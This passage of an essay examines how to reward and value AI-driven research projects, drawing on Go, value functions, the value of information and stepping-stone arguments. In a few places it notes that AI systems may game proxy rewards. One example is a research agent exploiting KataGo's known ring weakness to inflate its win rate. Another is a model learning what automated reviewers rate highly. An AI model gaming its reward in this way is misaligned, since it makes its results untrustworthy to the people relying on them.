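Another option is to run every idea and use the result as the reward. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes training of this kind, in which a language model proposes a change to a training method and an automated system writes and runs the code. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, explains the reward. For ideas about improving a trained language model, it is that model's accuracy afterwards. For ideas about training one from scratch, it is 1 divided by the loss. An idea whose code fails gets 0.

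*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) summarises a system in which the average reward went up during training but the best reward didn't. The ideas became less varied and collapsed towards simple ones, and those that came with longer reasoning were less likely to run successfully.

Suppose a simple idea always runs and gives an accuracy of 0.5, while a more ambitious idea gives 0.7 but its code works only a quarter of the time. The ambitious idea's average reward is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so training favours the simple one. Yet a laboratory needs the ambitious idea to work only once, and ten attempts would give it a 94% chance of at least one success. AlphaTensor's search used the best quarter of its predicted outcomes for a similar reason.

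The researchers tried to fix the problem by penalising ideas that shared too many words with those from the previous round. This didn't markedly improve the results, perhaps partly because different wording doesn't guarantee a different idea. They also tried rewarding longer reasoning, which stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose.

A better executor might help more, because complex ideas would then fail less often for reasons unrelated to their merit. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* reports that the system's developers chose this as their next step. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, also picked a better executor, while Claude Opus 4.5 picked a change to the learning method. Opus's answer was marked wrong, although nobody had compared the two options. Changing the learning method, for example by rewarding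 the best result in a group, seems at least as reasonable.

### Learning from critics' opinions

That test takes its labels from the authors' decisions. Other systems use the opinions of people or language models, which are much quicker to collect than experimental results. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each of five raters' scores for ideas. Two of the raters are researchers and three are language models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its labels from benchmark results. A model trained on these labels picked the better of two ideas 71% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5. Citations could also serve as labels, but they partly measure fashion and the authors' fame.

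*DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is an ambitious attempt to learn from opinions about hypotheses. Several agents propose, revise and combine hypotheses in the life sciences, each with a plan for testing it, criteria for interpreting the results and a list of alternative explanations. Critic agents compare the hypotheses without information about where they came from. The system turns these comparisons into ratings, traces which agents' actions contributed to the highly rated hypotheses, and trains a 27-billion-parameter model to repeat those actions. It also revises the agents' workflow, then starts new investigations with the updated model.

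The slow expert here is a group of agents that search the evidence and criticise one another's proposals, and training distils their more successful actions into the model. The system can learn before anyone has run an experiment, so it doesn't depend on the small supply of finished projects. But this also means it trains without a final result, like the win or loss that AlphaGo Zero learned from.

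After two rounds, the average quality score rose from 4.86 to 5.39. This score is also automated, so part of what the model learned may be what automated reviewers rate highly. Zhong and colleagues therefore also used human ratings, which they describe as preliminary. In those ratings, a typical revision by their model improved a hypothesis by 0.07 points, compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

They also checked the hypotheses against research published after the model's training data ended. They linked 6.3% of its hypotheses to a later paper that offered something concrete, such as a change of design or a gap in the evidence to test, compared with 2.5% for GPT-6 and 2.3% for Claude Opus 5. This is better evidence than the quality score because the papers come from outside the system. It shows that other scientists were interested in similar questions, but the hypotheses could still be false.

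### Go as the final check

Jang's proposal to train research agents on Go would give them a terminal outcome that is hard to dispute. He described two loops on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In the inner loop, the agent does ordinary research engineering, such as fixing a distributed training system, judging whether an idea will work, or predicting how a change will affect the relationship between computing power and playing strength. In the outer loop, the resulting Go program plays games, for example against KataGo, and its win rate shows whether the research succeeded.

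Go has some advantages over the benchmarks in this section. Building a strong player raises many of the same problems as training language models or robots, and Jang thinks building one probably required the discovery of deep learning. An outer loop based on Go could therefore in principle reward a very deep idea. Jang doesn't know how to design earlier rewards for such a long problem, but he suggests that language models might supply some feedback along the way, which would bring opinions back into the inner loop.

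Jang also values Go because it is hard to cheat, but a win rate against KataGo alone would be easy to inflate. The ring trick is now public, and a research agent rewarded for beating KataGo might well use it. The final check would need a variety of opponents, preferably including some the agent had never met.

The cost would also limit how much an agent could learn. If a full training run costs $3,000, in line with Jang's estimate, 100 projects with one final run each would cost $300,000. Testing 20 decisions per project at full scale would raise this to $6 million. Smaller boards and shorter runs would be far cheaper, but the final check would then be another proxy.

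Patel objected that people improve what they can measure, while the broader ability to do useful work is hard to measure. Even in Go, he said, it would be hard to identify something like the scaling-laws paper by win rate. He also asked whether separate improvements add up. He had heard rumours that training runs at some AI laboratories had failed because ideas that were good individually interacted badly. An agent credited for each improvement separately could make the same mistake.

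Jang thinks many improvements overlap because they make up for the same shortage of computing power. He also suspects that some of the methods that made KataGo's training so efficient matter less on today's chips, so a value function trained on which ideas worked in 2019 would overrate them now.

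## Whether an unfinished research project has a value like a game position

Unlike a training method, a Go position doesn't lose value when hardware improves. Go has no chance or hidden information, so a powerful enough computer could work out the best strategy from any position, as Jang pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Each position therefore has one value under perfect play, whoever is playing.

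AlphaGo's value network predicted the results of games between imperfect players, but Go still has a fixed standard in perfect play. That standard is much less useful for research, because a perfect researcher who already knew all the facts wouldn't need to do experiments.

### What someone has to fix first

The definition of a value function still works for a project, but it leaves five things open:

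- what counts as the project's state
- who continues it
- how much money and time they have
- when the project ends for the purpose of judging it
- what counts as return.

The value is then

V(s, b) = E[R by time T | s, b, π],

where s is the state, b the remaining budget, π the policy of whoever continues, T the end date and R the return. Changing any of these can change the number.

In Go, the state is slightly more than the stones on the board, because the rule against repeating positions makes earlier moves matter. A research project's state is harder to write down. In *PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), it includes the task, the available plans, the record of past attempts and their costs, and the remaining budget. The plans belong in the state because, unlike legal moves in Go, they don't exist until someone makes the effort to think of them.

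A team leaves much of what it knows, such as a suspicion that one instrument is unreliable, out of the written record. A value based on the record is therefore an average over all the projects that would look the same on paper. MIRA's critic has even less information, since it reads only a selection of the record.

As in Go, the value also depends on who continues. Suppose success is worth 10 and further work takes resources worth 1. For a team with a 0.4 chance of success, the project is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. For a team with a 0.05 chance, continuing is worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, so that team should stop, and the project is worth 0 to it.

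The best next step can depend on how much of the budget is left, even when the evidence stays the same. Yu and colleagues' research agent, PrimeScientist, chooses between branches of a tree of research plans. If it has evaluated both branches, it picks each with a probability proportional to Q^α, where Q is the branch's average result and α is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget left, capped at 10. With averages of 0.6 and 0.5, it picks the better branch about 55% of the time at the start, 71% with a fifth of the budget left and 86% with a tenth left. Early on, trying the weaker branch may produce information that the agent still has the budget to use.

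On 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist's average reward was 10.3% higher than that of AutoResearch, a simpler agent that keeps building on its current best attempt. PrimeScientist made about half as many attempts with the same budget of language-model tokens. Yu and colleagues also found that adjusting exploration to the remaining budget gave better overall results than fixed rules. But their budget didn't include elapsed time or the experiments' computing hours, which a laboratory would have to count.

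### Why a failed experiment can raise the value

Suppose a research team has two equally likely hypotheses about a disease, and exactly one is right. Developing a treatment from either one costs 4, success pays 10, and the budget allows only one attempt. If the team guesses, the project's expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1.

If a decisive test that costs 1 is also available, the team runs it, develops a treatment from the surviving hypothesis and succeeds, so the project is worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 before the test. After the test it is worth 6, whatever the result. The project has therefore gained value even if the team believed in the hypothesis that failed and feels that it has lost months of work.

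If the team always intended to run the test, the project's value rises from 5 to 6 only because the forecast no longer has to subtract 1 point for running it. If the team would otherwise have guessed, the value rises from 1 to 6. The formula used to train OpenAI Five, which compares forecasts before and after a step, gives the test a credit of −1 + 6 − 5 = 0 in the first case and −1 + 6 − 1 = +4 in the second. The credit for an experiment therefore depends on what the forecaster had expected the team to do.

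The same unfinished project is worth 1 to a researcher who guesses and 5 to one who tests, and would be worth 6 to one who somehow knew the right hypothesis from the start.

The test isn't always this useful:

| Situation | Value without the test | Value with the test |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, decisive test | 1 | 5 |
| One attempt, test right 80% of the time | 1 | 3 |
| One attempt, test right 60% of the time | 1 | 1 |
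| Enough money to try both hypotheses, decisive test | 4 | 5 |
| Team can develop only one of the hypotheses, decisive test | 1 | 2 |

Whether a negative result helps depends on what the team can do next. With enough money for both attempts, the team can try one hypothesis and turn to the other if it fails, so the test adds only 1. In the last row, the team can develop only one hypothesis, and the project's value falls from 2 to 0 if the test rules it out.

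### The value of information and of computation

*Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) credits Ronald Howard with first working out mathematically what information is worth. In his approach, information is valuable because it can improve a later decision. In the disease example, perfect information raises the value from 1 to 6, so no test is worth more than 5 to the team.

The same idea applies to thinking. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes how James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that a program could choose its calculations by how much they were likely to improve its decision. Good wanted to use this to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea, now called rational metareasoning, and applied it to Othello. They treated each calculation as an action that takes time, and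 stopping to make the real move as another action.

The same mathematics covers experiments and calculations. Each has a cost, changes what the decision-maker believes and may change the decision. Hay and colleagues show that if every calculation costs the same, the best policy's expected number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by that cost. For the disease team, whose tests cost 1 each, the limit is an average of five tests.

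They also show that the value of checking one option depends on the others. In a research version of their example, a team has a risky project equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a safer one equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a fallback of known value. If the fallback is worth 0, learning the risky project's value improves the final choice by 0.25 on average, while learning the safer project's value adds nothing, because the team would choose the safer project either way. If the fallback is worth 1, learning the safer project's value adds 0.375 on average, and learning the risky project's value still adds 0.25. A program that scored each experiment without considering the team's other options would get one of these cases wrong.

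Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that choosing the experiment that would reduce uncertainty most can go arbitrarily badly, even if the uncertainty is about which decision is best. For example, there might be two independent yes-or-no questions. On the first, both answers are equally likely, and a wrong guess loses 0.01. On the second, one answer has a 90% chance of being right, and a wrong guess loses 1. Answering the first question provides 1 bit of information and avoids an average loss of 0.005. Answering the second provides only 0.47 bits but avoids an average loss of 0.1, which is twenty times as much.

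Tuisov's proof would also apply to JANUS's information score, although Liu and colleagues partly make up for this by combining that score with one for expected improvement.

Looking only one step ahead causes another problem. The disease team might have to build an instrument, for 0.5, before it can run the decisive test. Building the instrument provides no evidence about either hypothesis, so a one-step calculation values it at −0.5, and the team guesses. If the calculation includes the test, building the instrument makes the project worth 10 − 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5 instead of 1. Tuisov points out that a full calculation includes the options each step opens up, but is usually too hard to do exactly. A learned value function is one way to approximate it.

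Tuisov's theory assumes that a procedure's steps matter only through their effect on the final decision and the resources they use. Many experiments also produce something useful, such as a dataset, or do harm, so a laboratory would have to include those effects in the return.

### Results that become important later

A finding may become important because of what other people do with it. Scaling laws matter so much because companies went on to build far larger language models. Patel's question about recognising the scaling-laws paper in 2015 is difficult partly because the paper's importance depended on events that hadn't happened yet.

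But a value function always averages over events that haven't happened. The definition only needs to set a date for judging the result and count the rest of the field among the people who continue the work, somewhat as a position's value in poker depends on the opponent's strategy. A paper's value in 2015, judged by its effects up to 2025, is then well defined, even if it is low and nobody can calculate it.

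A low value might have been correct given what people knew. If one in 1,000 similar papers turns out to be worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing, a funder who can't tell them apart should value each at 1, including the one that succeeds. But checking these estimates would take a very long time, because a record of 1,000 such papers has about a 37% chance of containing none that succeeded. Judging papers earlier would give quicker results but would miss those whose influence comes late. The objection is therefore mostly about the difficulty of measuring value.

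In Jang's example of deep learning and its sceptical committees, the project's value also depends on who continues the work. A project might be certain to succeed after ten years but have to pass a review every year, with an 80% chance each time. It would then have only about an 11% chance of reaching the end. Its value is low if it depends on those committees and high if the researchers have secure funding. A value function trained on the records of projects that committees cancelled would learn the lower value, and a funder who used it would cancel more such projects.

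### Stepping stones

The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal, so a search that rewards resemblance will miss them. Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, used their argument in a talk described in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). She said that nobody in the 1800s could have built a personal computer by improving the abacus. They would have needed the vacuum tube, which inventors developed to amplify radio signals. She quoted the book's claim that "No prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind."

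The claim is too strong, because people sometimes take important steps with the final goal in mind. The Manhattan Project, for example, built plants to enrich uranium in order to make a bomb. But the weaker claim, that many important steps come from people with other goals, is enough to make scoring projects by their apparent distance from an objective unreliable. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) applies this idea to automated science, where progress may depend on steps that nobody anticipated.

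Stanley and Lehman's experiments included mazes in which heading straight for the exit leads a robot into a dead end. A program that scores positions by their distance from the exit will rate a spot just behind the last wall above the start of the long way round. A value function would rate the start of the long way round higher, because it measures the chance of eventually getting out, and that chance is poor behind the wall. Similarly, Strassen's first move in TensorGame makes the tensor look further from zero but leads to the shortest known solution. Resemblance to the goal is therefore a bad proxy for the value of a stepping stone, but that value may still exist.

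Even if an unfinished research project has a value like a game position's, that value is harder to learn. A robot can run through a maze thousands of times to find out which detours work, but people invented the vacuum tube only once. The tube had an obvious use in its own time, so a funder could have supported it without thinking of computers. The value is hardest to judge when a step has no immediate use and leads to something nobody has yet imagined.

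Stanley and Lehman's alternative, novelty search, ranks candidates by how different they are from earlier ones and ignores the objective. Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, notes that in a large space this can waste most of the effort on regions that lead nowhere, and finds that adding back a measure of performance helps the search find and keep useful steps. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), people instead choose promising candidates from those novelty search produces, without an explicit objective. Raileanu suggests letting a language model judge what people would find interesting. Someone who keeps a candidate because it looks promising is estimating its value, though without a final result to check the estimate against.

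Some evidence suggests that useful intermediate signals exist when the problem is fixed. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs. Most inputs reveal no bug, but the tester can see which ones reached a part of the program that earlier inputs hadn't, and build on those.

He and colleagues gave similar feedback to an agent that had to discover the laws of a simulated world. After each experiment, the agent received the size of its current law's errors relative to the noise, and the range of conditions it had already explored. In one world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent without this feedback scored 0.4 for its explanation, below the pass mark of 0.75. With the feedback, it found in the fourth round that its errors were far too large to be noise, tested whether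 the particles differed in kind, and scored 1.0. He and colleagues ran the agent only once with the feedback and once without, and call the result an existence proof. It still shows how an agent can recognise a useful next step without knowing how close it is to the answer.

### Goals that change

Pfizer first tested sildenafil as a treatment for angina, a heart condition. After volunteers reported an unexpected effect, the company developed it for impotence and sold it as Viagra. The project failed if the return is defined as a drug for angina, but succeeded if it is defined as a profitable drug. Under the second definition, an accurate value function would have given the project some credit from the start for the chance of an unexpected use.

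*Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) makes this kind of reply to Stanley and Lehman, who cite Elvis Presley as an example of discovery without an objective because his signature sound emerged while he and his band were playing around in the studio. The paper argues that the band did have an objective, which was to record a good song, and that innovators often have a goal at a much higher level than the goals people usually give to an optimisation program.

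Defining a project's value by a higher-level goal keeps that value well defined when the plan changes, but makes the return harder to measure. A computer can more easily check whether a drug trial met its target than whether a song is good. Raileanu similarly notes that AlphaGo was given its objective, while much of the work in science is deciding what counts as progress.

A broad goal doesn't cover every change. He and colleagues limit their proposal to a declared research problem and exclude cases where the researcher changes what counts as the problem or as a discovery. If a project leads its field to adopt new standards for what counts as an explanation, someone has to decide whether to judge it by the old standards or the new ones. Each choice gives a value, but no number of past projects can show which is right, so here the objection does concern how the value is defined.

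### Disagreement about worth

People also disagree about a project's worth when nothing changes. Two funders may agree on how three projects will score on treatments and on understanding, yet value the projects differently because one cares mostly about treatments and the other about understanding.

| Project | Treatments | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 1 |

If treatments get a weight of w and understanding gets 1 − w, A is worth 2 + 6w and B is worth 9 − 6w. A is better when w is above about 0.58, and B is better below that. C is worse than both at any weight, so the funders can reject it without settling their disagreement.

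A single value function requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers don't think rationality requires this, and that most decision theorists ask only that someone could fill in the gaps without making the preferences inconsistent. A laboratory with incomplete preferences would then have several possible value functions, one for each way of filling in the gaps. It could act confidently where they agree, as on project C, but it would have to choose between A and B itself, because its preferences don't define which is more valuable and better forecasting wouldn't change that.

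A laboratory that has to pick one project often needs only a ranking of its options, including the option of stopping if every project is worse than doing nothing. But producing that ranking may still require numerical values for the possible results. If one project is sure to produce a small result and another has a 10% chance of producing a large one, the second has the higher expected value only if the large result is worth more than ten times as much as the small one.

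Another reply is that funders already make such estimates. A grant panel can't fund everyone, so it has to compare projects with different aims, uncertain results and distant benefits, and its decisions implicitly rank them. This is good evidence that comparison is possible, but much weaker evidence that the comparisons are accurate, since panels rarely learn how the proposals they rejected would have turned out. A funder could find out more by supporting a random sample of those proposals, much as DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero finish some games it would have resigned.
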